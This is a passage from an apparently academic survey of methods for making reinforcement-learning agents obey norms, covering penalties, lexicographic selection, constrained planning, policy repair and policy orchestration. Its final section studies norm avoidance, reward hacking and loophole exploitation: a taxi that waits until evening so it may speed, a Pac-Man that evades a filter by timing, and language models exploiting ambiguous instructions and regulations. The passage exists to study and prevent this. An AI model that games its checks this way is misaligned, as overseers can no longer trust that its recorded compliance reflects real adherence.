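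- **Taxi-D:** This map offers a short cut across a piece of pavement. A taxi with strict lexicographic selection did not take it. A taxi that tolerated one expected violation took the short cut and earned a higher reward.

Early in training for Taxi-B, the average reward fell along with the number of violations, because the taxi had first found the passenger on the road and then learned not to stop there. Its reward recovered once it found the passenger at the parking spot. If training had ended before that recovery, the taxi would have learned to obey the rules but not to pick up the passenger.

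The experiments show that the taxi can learn from the judge's verdicts, but Alcaraz compared only two versions of π-NoCCHIO, so the results don't show that a second Q-function works better than a penalty. The grid is also small enough for the agent to store a separate estimate for every state and action.

### Penalty weights, strict priority and tolerance

In Alcaraz's example, lexicographic selection always picks action A, which has no expected violations, no matter how large the rewards are for the other two actions.

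A large enough penalty gives the same result as lexicographic selection if the agent has finitely many policies. Let D be the largest difference in reward between any two policies, and let d be the gap between the lowest level of violations and the next lowest. Any penalty above D/d is enough, because the added penalty for exceeding the lowest level is then larger than any reward the agent could gain by doing so. In the example, D/d is 10/0.2 = 50, which is more than necessary but safe.

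This reasoning fails if the reward has no upper limit. Alcaraz points out that the agent may then always find a reward high enough to make a violation worthwhile. For example, if the taxi loses 1,000 points for a violation, it still comes out ahead by committing one for a customer who offers an extra 1,001 points.

A penalty can also fail to match strict priority when rewards are limited, if the agent can make the risk of violation arbitrarily small. Suppose an agent can accept any risk of violation ε between 0 and 1, for a reward of 10 + √ε. With a penalty of 100, its best choice is a risk of 1 in 40,000, whereas lexicographic selection chooses no risk at all. A larger penalty makes the risk smaller but never removes it, so no penalty is exactly equivalent to strict priority. Such a small risk would hardly matter in practice.

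Alcaraz also considers multiplying the reward by 0 after a violation, but rejects this because it would raise a negative reward to 0 and add no further penalty for a second violation.

Strict priority is too sensitive to tiny differences. If training has not quite finished, two equally good actions might have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, and the agent will discard the second. Alcaraz therefore proposes *δ-lexicographic selection*, which keeps every action within a tolerance δ of the best one and then picks the most rewarding of them. With a tolerance of 0.3, the agent keeps A and C and picks C. Norm-guided learning can instead use a fixed limit on violations. The two methods differ when every option is bad. If the options have 2 and 2.2 expected violations, a fixed limit of 0.3 leaves only the first, but a tolerance of 0.3 allows both.

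A tolerance can also select compromises that no penalty would. Suppose the agent has a fourth action, with 0.5 expected violations and a reward of 16. It beats B only if the penalty is above 8, and it beats C only if the penalty is below 3.33, so no penalty selects it. A tolerance of 0.6 selects it, because that rules out only B and the fourth action has the highest reward of those left.

However, a tolerance applies to each decision separately, so violations can add up. In Taxi-D, a taxi with a tolerance of 1 could accept a violation at one short cut and, if it came to another later, accept a second violation there. An agent that accepts an extra 0.2 expected violations in each of ten decisions can expect two more violations in all.

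### A weaker ranking of norms

Neufeld and colleagues (2026) also argue that strict priority is unsuitable for uncertain environments. A driverless car whose first priority is to avoid collisions will never leave the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Pac-Man behaved in the same way when it stayed still in the larger maze.

They keep the normative restraining bolt but choose its penalties differently. First they define a score for a trained policy:

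ζ = E[ G / r_max ] + Σ bᵏ⁽ⁱ⁾ E[ 1 − vᵢ / vᵢ_max ]

G is the reward earned in a game and r_max is the highest possible reward. vᵢ is the number of times the agent violates norm i, vᵢ_max is the highest possible number, and k(i) is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. If the designer chooses a large enough b, this score reproduces a strict ranking, provided that some policy satisfies it. If b is close to 1, all the norms count about as much as the reward.

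Suppose the ban on collisions has rank 1 and b is 10. If one trip in 100,000 causes a collision and a completed trip earns the full reward of 1, the expected penalty for leaving the garage is 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001. This is much smaller than the reward, so driving is the better policy.

The score also allows trade-offs between norms. Suppose two policies earn the same reward under two norms of ranks 2 and 1. The first policy violates the more important norm 6% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The second violates them 4% and 35% of the time. Under a strict ranking of the norms, the second policy is better. With b = 10, the first policy scores 100 × 0.02 = 2 worse on the more important norm but 10 × 0.30 = 3 better on the other, so its overall score is better. Its overall score would be worse if b were above 15.

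The agent learns from ζ only indirectly, through penalties chosen by a search program. The program tries sets of penalties between 50 and 5,000 points, trains five policies with each set, and uses ζ to score how they play. After 100 attempts, it keeps the best set. The chosen penalty for eating a ghost when this is banned was 1,637 points, about eight times what a ghost is worth.

Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with two standard neural-network methods. DQN estimates Q-values, and PPO adjusts the policy directly. The table gives averages over 20 policies with 10,000 games each. "Deadline" is the duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100, and this duty outranks the bans.

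| Norms | Method | Deadline missed | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 (all ghosts) | 84% | 1490 |
| Eat no ghosts | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Eat only blue ghosts | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1214 |
| Deadline | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1441 |
| Deadline, eat no ghosts | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% | 909 |
| Deadline, eat no ghosts | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% | 44 |
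| Deadline, eat only blue ghosts | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% | 1223 |
| Deadline, eat no ghosts, pause after eating one | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% | 1030 |

PPO handled the direct conflict well. The deadline requires Pac-Man to eat one ghost and the ban forbids eating any more, and Pac-Man ate 1.03 ghosts on average. DQN won fewer than one game in five with the same norms. PPO also learned the contrary-to-duty obligation to pause after eating a ghost, and broke it only about three times in 1,000 games.

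Neufeld and colleagues also examined how b affects an agent that has to meet the deadline but may eat only blue ghosts. Raising b improved compliance with the deadline only slightly, and Pac-Man ate many more orange ghosts. This supports using a weaker ranking, at least in this game.

When eating any ghost was banned, the DQN and PPO agents ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, compared with 0.06 for OFTEN-DeepRL and 0.19 for "policy fixes", two methods that use planning. The advantage was less clear when eating blue ghosts was allowed. PPO ate 0.024 orange ghosts per game and DQN ate 0.053, compared with 0.03 and 0.05 for the planning methods. The restraining bolt needs more training than the planning methods, but it requires only a description of each violation instead of the abstract model of the game that they need.

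The search for penalties also takes a lot of computing time. Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so 100 attempts that each train five policies take about 2,500 hours. The search does not always find the best penalties. With the deadline and permission to eat blue ghosts, a different set of penalties reduced DQN's missed deadlines from 17% to 8% and the orange ghosts it ate from 0.21 to 0.05 per game. In the simpler merchant world, the search and the exact method found different penalties that led to the same policy.

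The researchers also trained DQN on images of the game, although they still supplied the correct labels for judging violations. It learned the ban on eating ghosts, with about one violation in 1,000 games. When only blue ghosts were allowed, it ate more orange ones than before, because scared ghosts turn so pale that their colours are hard to tell apart. Training on images failed when norms conflicted. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for missing the deadline arrives long after the moves that caused it, and the agent did not learn the connection.

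## Planning under ethical constraints and switching between two policies

Penalties for violations work only if they are set to the right size. Two other designs do not change the task reward. In the first, a planner looks for the best policy among those that satisfy the norms. In the second, the agent learns one complete policy for its task and another for behaving well, and a controller switches between them.

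### A moral principle as a constraint

An *ethically compliant autonomous system*, as Svegliato and colleagues define it, has three parts, ⟨D, E, ρ⟩:

- The *decision-making model* D describes only the task. For a driverless car, it is an MDP with a map of the city, the available speeds and the time each action takes.
- The *ethical context* E is the norm store. It holds whatever the evaluator needs to know to judge the car's conduct, such as a list of forbidden states.
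- The *moral principle* ρ is the ethics evaluator. It approves or rejects a whole policy.

The planner maximises the task value subject to ρ. Since ρ evaluates whole policies, the planner can avoid dead ends. Svegliato and colleagues call ethical governors "myopic" because the governors evaluate only the next action.

A computer can solve this problem as a linear program. The unknowns are *occupancy measures*: μ(s, a) is the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The program is:

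maximise Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to

Σ μ(s′, a′) = d(s′) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every state s′

μ(s, a) ≥ 0

c(μ)

R(s, a) is the expected reward, T(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and d(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The first constraint means that the agent acts in a state as often as it starts or arrives there. The last constraint, c(μ), is the moral principle rewritten in terms of μ. In the finished policy, the probability of taking action a in state s is μ(s, a) divided by the sum of μ over all actions in s.

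Svegliato and colleagues translate simplified versions of three ethical theories into such constraints. Divine command theory, on which an act is wrong if a divine authority forbids it, becomes a set F of forbidden states:

T(s, a, f) μ(s, a) = 0, for every state s, action a and forbidden state f

Either the action can't lead to f, or the agent never takes it. The theory of prima facie duties, on which several basic duties can conflict, becomes a limit on total penalties:

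Σ μ(s, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) φ(s′) ≤ τ

Here φ(s′) is the penalty for all the duties neglected in s′, and τ is the tolerance. The third theory, virtue ethics, allows an action only if a moral exemplar took it in the same state in a recorded demonstration.

The first two constraints lead to different behavior in the driverless taxi example. Suppose the taxi stops on the road with probability p, for 100 points, and otherwise drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h, for 60 points. If stopping on the road is a forbidden state, p must be 0 and the taxi earns 60. If stopping on the road has a penalty of 1 and the tolerance is 0.25, the best policy is p = 0.25, which earns 25 + 45 = 70 on average. The taxi then breaks the law in a random quarter of cases, because the tolerance limits only the average penalty and the planner uses all of it when violations earn more points.

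Forbidding a state has the opposite drawback of ruling out any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of leading there. When outcomes are uncertain, this may leave no permissible policy. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise developers to reconsider the task model or the ethical context.

The constraint for duties also differs slightly from the principle it represents, because the principle sums penalties without discounting, while μ discounts later events. A policy that neglects duties late in a trip can therefore satisfy the constraint and still exceed the stated tolerance.

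### What the constraints cost a driverless car

Svegliato and colleagues tested the three theories on a simulated car. Each road has an 80% chance of light pedestrian traffic and a 20% chance of heavy pedestrian traffic. The car then drives at the speed limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. The reward depends on travel time. The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethics.

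| Constraint | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.6% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and driving at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.1% | 16.5% | 24.3% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.9% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Cautious exemplars | 21.1% | 22.4% | 27.9% |
| Exemplars who are cautious and avoid highways and crowded places | 40.9% | 94.4% | 30.3% |

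The second and fifth rows are identical although they represent different ethical theories. In both, the fastest acceptable way to drive is at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. What the norms required mattered more here than the theory behind them. The last row shows why the price is worth calculating. Avoiding highways and crowded places nearly doubles the cost of one trip but adds little to another.

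In the user study, seven experts had to program a car that would drive too fast for the traffic at most once per trip on average and never exceed the limit in heavy traffic. Defining an ethical context took them 24 minutes on average, and all the resulting policies were optimal and met the requirements. Editing the reward instead took 45 minutes, and most of the policies were too slow or broke the rules. The study was small, and its task suited the method because a tolerance expresses limits like "at most once on average".

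If the program has a solution, it is the best policy that satisfies the constraint, but only within the model. A car whose ethical context includes pedestrians but not wildlife can hit a deer without violating its constraint. Svegliato and colleagues suggest documenting such gaps in the owner's manual. They also suggest requiring a policy to satisfy every stakeholder's principle when stakeholders disagree, although each added principle makes it more likely that no policy satisfies them all.

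*Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, extends this kind of planning with frameworks for tasks in which the agent has to consider a moral community. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, by Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), extends it to planning with several moral theories at once when outcomes are uncertain. Their test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

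### Checking a policy against an obligation

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives designers one method for checking whether an existing policy is acceptable and another for repairing it. Its example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds and should avoid a children's playground with a probability of at least 75%.

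They express this in a deontic logic called Expected Act Utilitarianism. In this logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever its optimal actions guarantee, where "optimal" means having the highest expected reward. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extend the definition from single actions to whole policies. Their program checks an obligation in three steps:

1. It computes the policy that maximises the task reward.
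2. It deletes every action that this policy doesn't choose. What remains is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices.
3. A model checker, a program that tests formulas against such models, determines whether the chain meets the required probability.

In this logic, obligations follow from the reward, so a drone whose best route crosses the playground has no obligation to avoid it and violates nothing by crossing. Designers have to decide for themselves what the drone ought to do, and treat a failed check as a sign that the reward doesn't lead to that behavior.

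The same definition prevents the logic from representing a conflict between two duties, because an optimal policy cannot both guarantee an outcome and rule it out. Designers can still impose two requirements that no policy can meet together, and the logic provides no way to choose between them.

It does handle contrary-to-duty obligations. In one test, the drone had a duty to fly to a checkpoint, but the wind pushed it north towards the playground. The researchers checked what it ought to do next by starting it from that position. There, it was obliged to return to its original starting point with a probability of at least 60%, so that it could try again.

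The check is fast enough for fairly large models. For a model of a cart balancing a pole, with 50,000 states and over 3 million transitions, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an old processor.

### Repairing the policy

The drone moves in the chosen direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips in another direction. The best policy for the task has an expected reward of 142, but it almost always crosses the playground. To repair it, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas calculate two gradients. One shows how a small change in each action probability would affect the chance of avoiding the playground, and the other shows how it would affect the reward. They tried three ways of changing the policy:

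| Method | Expected reward | Chance of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 142 | near 0 |
| Blend the original with the safest policy | about 110 | near 100% |
| Follow the average of the two gradients | just under 110 | near 100% |
| Alternate between the gradients | almost 120 | about 75% |

Blends of the two policies earned less reward than the safest policy, so the best acceptable blend was the safest policy itself. The alternating method follows the avoidance gradient while the chance of avoiding the playground is below 75%, and the reward gradient once it is above. This method lost only about 15% of the reward, but the chance of avoidance oscillated around the threshold, so designers need to check the final policy and keep a version whose chance of avoidance is above 75%.

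The researchers also considered an exception that would let the drone cross the playground if it visited a checkpoint, where staff would inspect its cargo. The policy that visited the checkpoint earned less than 40 because it had no memory, so it couldn't choose a faster route after the inspection than before it. The formula was also looser than the norm, since it required only that a policy likely to cross the playground also be likely to visit the checkpoint. It did not require the visit to come first or to happen on the same flight as the crossing.

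The repair requires known transition probabilities, but the rewards can be unknown. In 24 random grid worlds, an agent had to discover the rewards while a shield blocked actions that would violate its obligation. When the agent learned only from rewards, its chance of complying without the shield fell below 20% on average. With the alternating method, that chance rose towards the 75% threshold but levelled off below it. A policy that did reach the threshold could work without the shield.

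If designers estimate the transition probabilities from data, as in the pole-balancing test, an error can change whether a route is judged acceptable. Suppose the drone's route includes two steps beside the playground, with a 10% chance of slipping into it at each. The drone then has a 0.9² = 81% chance of avoiding the playground, which is acceptable. If the true chance of slipping is 15%, the chance of avoiding the playground is only 0.85² ≈ 72%, which is too low.

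### Improving a policy one state at a time

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published by Makarova and Abbas in June 2025, starts from an acceptable policy and tries to make it more profitable. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It finds the policy with the highest probability of meeting the requirement.
2. It goes through the states one by one. In each, it keeps only the actions that leave the probability of success from that state at or above the threshold.
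3. It switches to the most rewarding of these actions if this improves the policy.
4. It stops when a complete pass changes nothing.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the result is a local optimum, which means that no acceptable change in a single state would improve it. A much better policy may still exist. In one test with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26.0, while the best acceptable policy was worth 78.7. Occasional random choices help it move past local optima, but on a harder requirement in the same world, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

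The proof also assumes that step 2 keeps every policy acceptable, which is not always true. The step tests the probability from the state under revision, while the norm applies to the probability from the start state. Suppose a drone must reach the hospital with a probability of at least 50%. It has a 60% chance of reaching a crossroads, and from there the safest move succeeds 90% of the time, so the overall probability is 54%. Another move at the crossroads earns more and passes the test because it succeeds 60% of the time, but switching to it lowers the overall probability to 36%. Designers should therefore check the finished policy's probability from the start state, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments.

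This algorithm also takes the transition probabilities as given. Makarova and Abbas say they are "not (yet) concerned with normative conflicts". Svegliato and colleagues' duties are more flexible about conflicts, because a policy may neglect one duty to fulfil another as long as the total penalty stays within the tolerance.

### Learning two policies from rewards and demonstrations

These methods all need someone to state the norm. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf et al., 2019) describes a method that instead infers the norm from examples of acceptable conduct, using a "vegan" version of Pac-Man in which the player should not eat ghosts.

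The examples were 100 games played by an artificial player. It had learned to avoid eating ghosts because it lost 1,000 points for each one, and it made a random move 3% of the time to imitate human error. The researchers used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards that would explain observed behaviour. They assumed that the reward depends on four events, and the method estimated a weight for each. As a check, they also applied it to games by a player whose only goal was to score points.

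| Event | Points in the game | Weight inferred from ordinary play | Weight inferred from compliant play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a pellet | +10 | +0.002 | +0.003 |
| Winning | +500 | +0.139 | +0.055 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +0.282 | −0.971 |
| Losing | −500 | −0.949 | −0.234 |

The largest negative weight in the last column belongs to eating ghosts, so the method recovered the ban. The relative sizes of the weights are less accurate. They make eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing, whereas for the artificial player eating a ghost was worth −800 points (200 − 1,000) and losing was worth −500. Many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour, and the algorithm produces several. The designer picks one after inspecting the resulting policies. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the weights blend the task with ethics, because they also include winning and eating pellets.

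The agent then learned two complete policies. The reward policy, trained on the game's own points, scored 1,676 on average. The constraint policy, trained on the inferred weights, scored 1,269 and ate almost no ghosts.

### How the controller switches

The controller, or *orchestrator*, is a *contextual bandit*, a learner that repeatedly chooses between a few options on the basis of some facts about the situation. Here the options are the two policies. At each step of training, it goes through the following cycle:

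1. It estimates how well each policy would do in the present situation. It adds some randomness to the estimates, so that it tries both policies.
2. It lets the policy with the higher estimate make the next move.
3. It scores the result and updates its estimate for that policy.

The 2018 version of the paper gives the score in full:

score = λ (r_C + γ V_C) + (1 − λ) (r_R + γ V_R)

r_C is the immediate reward according to the inferred weights, and V_C is the value of the next state if the constraint policy plays from then on. r_R and V_R are the same quantities for the game's points and the reward policy. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much the constraint matters.

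Pac-Man ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. The immediate rewards explain most of this change. The researchers rescaled the inferred weights to about the same overall size as the game's points, which makes eating a ghost worth roughly −930. The combined immediate reward for eating one is therefore positive if 200(1 − λ) is greater than 930λ, which means λ must be below about 0.18. The actual threshold was a little higher, presumably because the score also includes future rewards. A given λ has no fixed moral meaning, because rescaling the weights would move the threshold.

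At moderate values above the tipping point, the controller learned to use the constraint policy whenever a ghost was scared and the reward policy otherwise. Noothigattu and colleagues combined the policies instead of adding the two rewards together so that people could see which policy selected each move, but this does not explain why the policy selected that move.

The designers also helped the controller a good deal by choosing its input. Apart from a constant, it received only the distance to the nearest scared ghost, which is what matters for this norm. Before Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the controller has no information about where the ghosts are. The reward policy, which is rewarded for eating ghosts, could then lead Pac-Man to a pellet with ghosts on both sides, and the constraint policy would take over too late.

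This design does not guarantee a limit on violations. Its results depend on good demonstrations, a well-chosen list of events and facts, and λ. Even with λ = 1, the agent would be only as compliant as the constraint policy.

*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) adds that the method doesn't allow people to extract the constraints and use them elsewhere, and doesn't necessarily optimise both objectives jointly. Suppose the reward policy proposes going east, which is worth 10 for the task and 0 for the norm, and the constraint policy proposes going west, which is worth 0 for the task and 10 for the norm. Going north would be worth 8 for each. With equal weights, north is the best choice, but the controller can't choose it because neither policy proposes it. A planner that maximised the task value subject to at least 8 for the norm would go north.

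Later designs changed how the agent combines its objectives. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) compared a weighted average of two policies' values with MDFT, which models human deliberation as attending to one objective at a time. The average was worse at preserving the importance of the constraints. *MORAL* (2022) combines reward functions instead of policies, can learn from several experts, and infers the trade-off through active learning, so the designer doesn't have to set λ by hand.

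## Agents that learn to trigger exceptions to norms

Filters, penalties and planners are all meant to keep the number of violations low. But an agent can commit no violations and still do what a norm exists to prevent, if it first triggers an exception to that norm. The evaluator then reports no violation, because the exception has already defeated the norm by the time the agent acts.

### The taxi that waits for the evening

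Alcaraz noticed this norm avoidance in Taxi-B, where waiting is not penalized until the taxi has a passenger. Speeding is forbidden unless the taxi is late, and a taxi with a passenger in the evening counts as late. The trained taxi waited until evening and then drove fast, and the judge counted no violations.

Speeding gained the taxi at most 4.5 points out of about 140, since its score implies nine fast moves with the passenger, each saving half a point. In Taxi-A, where the taxi loses a point for each step it waits, Alcaraz reports no case of it waiting for the evening.

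Alcaraz's other example is a vegan Pac-Man that may eat an orange ghost in self-defence if the ghost is next to it. Eating a ghost earns 200 points, so Pac-Man gains by moving next to orange ghosts and then eating them. Alcaraz attributes this example to the 2022 experiments by Neufeld and colleagues, but none of the eight sets of norms they tested includes a self-defence exception, so the example is better treated as a thought experiment.

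Neufeld and colleagues tested something similar. In one version, a Pac-Man that had broken the ban by eating a ghost was then allowed to eat another of the same colour. In 1,000 games, it broke the ban 57 times and ate 68 ghosts, so it was allowed to eat 11 of them only because it had already broken the ban.

Neufeld describes a clearer case in a 2023 dissertation. The run-time filter had completely stopped an ordinary agent from eating ghosts in the tiny maze. Neufeld then trained a new agent with the filter switched on. This agent ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the evaluator recorded no violations. It had learned to reach the power pellet at the same moment as the ghost, which other agents had done only by accident. The filter had blocked the other ways of earning points for a ghost. When Neufeld also banned Pac-Man from the pellet's cell, the agent ate no ghosts and still won 81% of its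 games.

In this last case, the ban didn't apply when the evaluator checked, because the ghost wasn't scared yet. No exception was involved, so a method that tracks only exceptions would miss it.

### Norm avoidance and reward hacking

In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high reward but does badly at what its designers wanted, because the reward measures their aim imperfectly. One example is the merchant that Neufeld and colleagues described in 2024, which neglected its task and prolonged its journey to collect rewards for compliance. It didn't need an exception to any norm to do this.

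The taxi, by contrast, delivers its passenger. Its task reward may be exactly what the company wants, and the fault is in the violation count. Alcaraz notes that the two problems can occur separately or together.

The distinction isn't sharp, since the agent also learns from the violation count, which is an imperfect measure of whether the agent respects a norm's purpose. Still, the distinction affects how to fix the problem. Changing the task reward can remove the incentive, as the penalty for waiting seems to do in Taxi-A, but a later change may bring it back. A lasting fix has to change the norms or how the agent uses the verdicts.

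### When the agent is responsible for an exception

Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, presented several remedies and a set of benchmark examples. Alcaraz's thesis of March 2026 gives the details, including a definition that applies to single steps. A step can be norm-avoidant only if a norm is defeated and the agent fails to comply with it. Even then, the agent may have one of two excuses:

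- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant route to its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant route to one of its goals, and every compliant route to that goal would have defeated it.

As worded, the definition requires both excuses at once, but one must be enough. Alcaraz counts driving on the pavement as correct when a car meets a blocked road with no way around it, and that car has only the first excuse.

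To apply the definition, the agent has to know whether it caused the exception. It learns an estimate Q_D(s, a, n), which runs from 0 if norm n will stay in force after action a to −1 if the norm is certain to be defeated. The agent is responsible for the defeat if, for some other available action x,

Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

In other words, another action would have made the defeat less likely.

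One of Alcaraz's examples is an automated tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. If it leaves on time, the limit stays in force and Q_D is 0. If it waits to pick up more passengers, it will be late and Q_D is −1. A tram that waits is therefore responsible for its lateness. If a fault on the track would delay it either way, Q_D is −1 for both choices and the tram isn't responsible. The tram stores the result for the rest of the run, so it can't choose to wait and later use the delay to justify speeding.

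Q_D uses the worst value along a route rather than the sum of the values. A norm can stay defeated for many steps, so a sum would make the agent look responsible just for taking a longer route.

The test has no threshold, which could cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose obstacles block one road on 10% of trips and another on 11%. A car that takes the second road and meets an obstacle is responsible for the exception, even if it had a good reason to go that way.

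### Three ways of ordering the agent's priorities

Alcaraz's remedies use lexicographic selection with more criteria than the taxi's original two. For each step and each norm, the agent receives two signals. C is −1 if it fails to comply, and D is −1 if the norm is defeated. Both are otherwise 0. Violations follow from these signals:

V = min(0, C − D)

An agent that breaks a norm gets −1 − 0 = −1 if the norm is in force and −1 + 1 = 0 if the norm is defeated.

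From these signals and the task, the agent learns several estimates:

- Q_V covers violations.
- Q_C covers all non-compliance, even with defeated norms.
- Q_C† covers non-compliance only with norms that the agent is responsible for defeating.
- Q_G is the number of goals the agent will reach.
- Q_R is the task reward.

The three remedies rank these estimates as follows, with the most important on the left:

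Lex: Q_V ≻ Q_C† ≻ Q_R

Lex-C: Q_V ≻ Q_C† ≻ Q_G ≻ Q_C ≻ Q_R

Lex-O: Q_V ≻ Q_C‡ ≻ Q_G ≻ Q_C ≻ Q_R

*Lex* stops an agent from benefiting from exceptions it has caused. *Lex-C* ("compliant") also makes the agent prefer the most compliant route to its goals when somebody else caused the exception. *Lex-O* ("opportunist") replaces Q_C† with Q_C‡, which lets the agent use an exception it caused if the exception arose while it was pursuing a goal in a compliant way.

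### A blocked road and a shared energy supply

In one test case, an obstacle blocks the road. Cars may not drive on the pavement unless the road is completely blocked, so the ban is defeated. There is also a longer way around. The car's options compare as follows:

| Option | Q_V | Q_C† | Goals reached | Q_C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | lowest |
| Drive on the pavement | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | highest |
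| Take the longer way | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | in between |

Lex finds no difference between the options in the first two columns, since the car didn't put the obstacle there, so it chooses by reward and picks the pavement. Lex-C first rules out giving up, because that reaches no goal, and then the pavement, because of Q_C. The car therefore takes the longer way, which Alcaraz considers correct.

The other case involves a smart-grid controller that draws energy from a shared pool. It may buy more from the national grid only if it has drawn less from the pool than would be optimal. The controller meets this condition by giving some of its share to its neighbours, which is one of its goals. It could then buy energy and store it until prices rise, which would serve its other goal.

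Under Lex and Lex-C, the controller shares its energy but doesn't buy any. It could have drawn the full amount, so it is responsible for the exception. Lex-O exempts the controller because it caused the exception by helping its neighbours. Under Lex-O, the controller reaches both goals.

Alcaraz considers this the right result but acknowledges that others may disagree, and suggests that they use Lex-C. By the standard of those who disagree, Lex-C would get all six cases right and Lex-O only five. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on a moral judgement about this one example.

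### Results on the six cases

The table shows which policies behaved correctly by Alcaraz's standard. "Reward only" is the policy that maximises the task reward and ignores the norms.

| Case | Correct conduct | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked road, no way around | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blocked road, longer way around | take the longer way | no | no | yes | yes |
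| Controller can draw too little energy just to be allowed to buy more | draw the optimal amount | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Controller shares energy with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| Tram can leave late and then speed | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tram can wait at a busy stop to serve more people | wait, then keep to the limit and shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |
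| **Total correct** | | **1** | **4** | **5** | **6** |

When a method rated two routes as equally good, Alcaraz counted the worse one, so lucky choices don't inflate the totals. But the reward-only policy is a weak comparison, because in three of its five failures it violates the norm without creating an exception. A better comparison would be the taxi's original method, which minimises violations and then maximises reward. It would presumably fail at least four of the cases, since it doesn't penalise creating an exception that increases reward.

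The cases also favour the remedies. Alcaraz built the cases from three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent defeats the norm itself, whether it has a compliant route to its goal, and whether it has a second goal. The definition of norm avoidance uses nearly the same questions. A perfect score therefore shows that Lex-O implements the definition, but is little evidence that the definition captures the purpose of real norms. Each case has one norm, at most two goals and a handful of states, and the outcome of every action is certain. Alcaraz didn't test the remedies on the taxi that prompted them.

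Uncertain outcomes would be a harder test for Lex-O, which ranks the task reward last of five criteria. A tiny error in any of the first four estimates can therefore override the task reward. Alcaraz suggests allowing a tolerance at each stage, but that tolerance could also let an agent avoid norms slightly.

### Telling a reason from a pretext

More people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns, and Alcaraz cites research that attributes this partly to people wanting to use dog walking to get around the restrictions on going out. People who already had a dog, or who wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. Only their motive distinguished them from people who adopted a dog to avoid the restrictions. Alcaraz thinks that a law against such adoptions would be unfair to real dog lovers, but that designers can hold artificial agents to a stricter standard because machines have no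 right to a dog.

Lex-O uses the agent's list of goals in place of its motives. If "own a dog" is on the list, Lex-O exempts an agent that would never have adopted one without the lockdown. Similarly, the energy controller could give its neighbours a trivial amount of energy and then buy any amount, if that gift counted as reaching the goal. Alcaraz doubts that computation can solve this problem without more expert knowledge, and suggests studying agents' intentions with symbolic methods.

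Neufeld's dissertation raises a related problem with conflicts between norms. A parent who speeds to get a dying child to hospital doesn't deserve a penalty, because the emergency was beyond their control. But if an agent's own actions led to the conflict, a penalty might be appropriate whatever it does next. Norm-guided learning treats both cases the same because it counts obeying the stronger norm as full compliance.

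The remedies also require more information than the taxi's original design. For Lex-C and Lex-O, someone has to label the steps that reach a goal, and a goal that the agent can achieve three times needs three labels. Alcaraz hopes that existing methods for discovering subgoals could do some of this labelling. The number of estimates also grows. With three norms and two goals, Lex-C needs 15, while the original taxi had two. Lex needs no goal labels, but it fails when someone else causes the exception.

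Agents could also defeat norms for one another, which Alcaraz leaves to future work. Suppose two taxis take turns blocking the road so that the other is allowed to drive on the pavement. Each taxi's exception has an external cause, so under the test neither taxi is responsible for its own exception. If there is no other route, the definition excuses them both. To catch them, an evaluator would have to check how each taxi's actions affect the norms that apply to the other.

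### Loopholes in ordinary language

Independent research has found similar behaviour in language models given instructions in ordinary language. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) gives the example of a model whose goal is to keep its gold rings. When a user asks for "some" of them, the model hands over one. This fits the wording of the request, though the user probably wanted more.

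*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) has models search old versions of real regulations, in areas such as tax and securities law, for profitable strategies that nominally comply. A second model checks whether each strategy uses a loophole that regulators later closed, and people check that model's judgements. In one example, company insiders may sell shares under a plan they set up in advance. An insider could set up such a plan just before an earnings report, until an amendment banned new plans by people with inside information. This closely resembles norm avoidance, because the insider creates the exception to use it.

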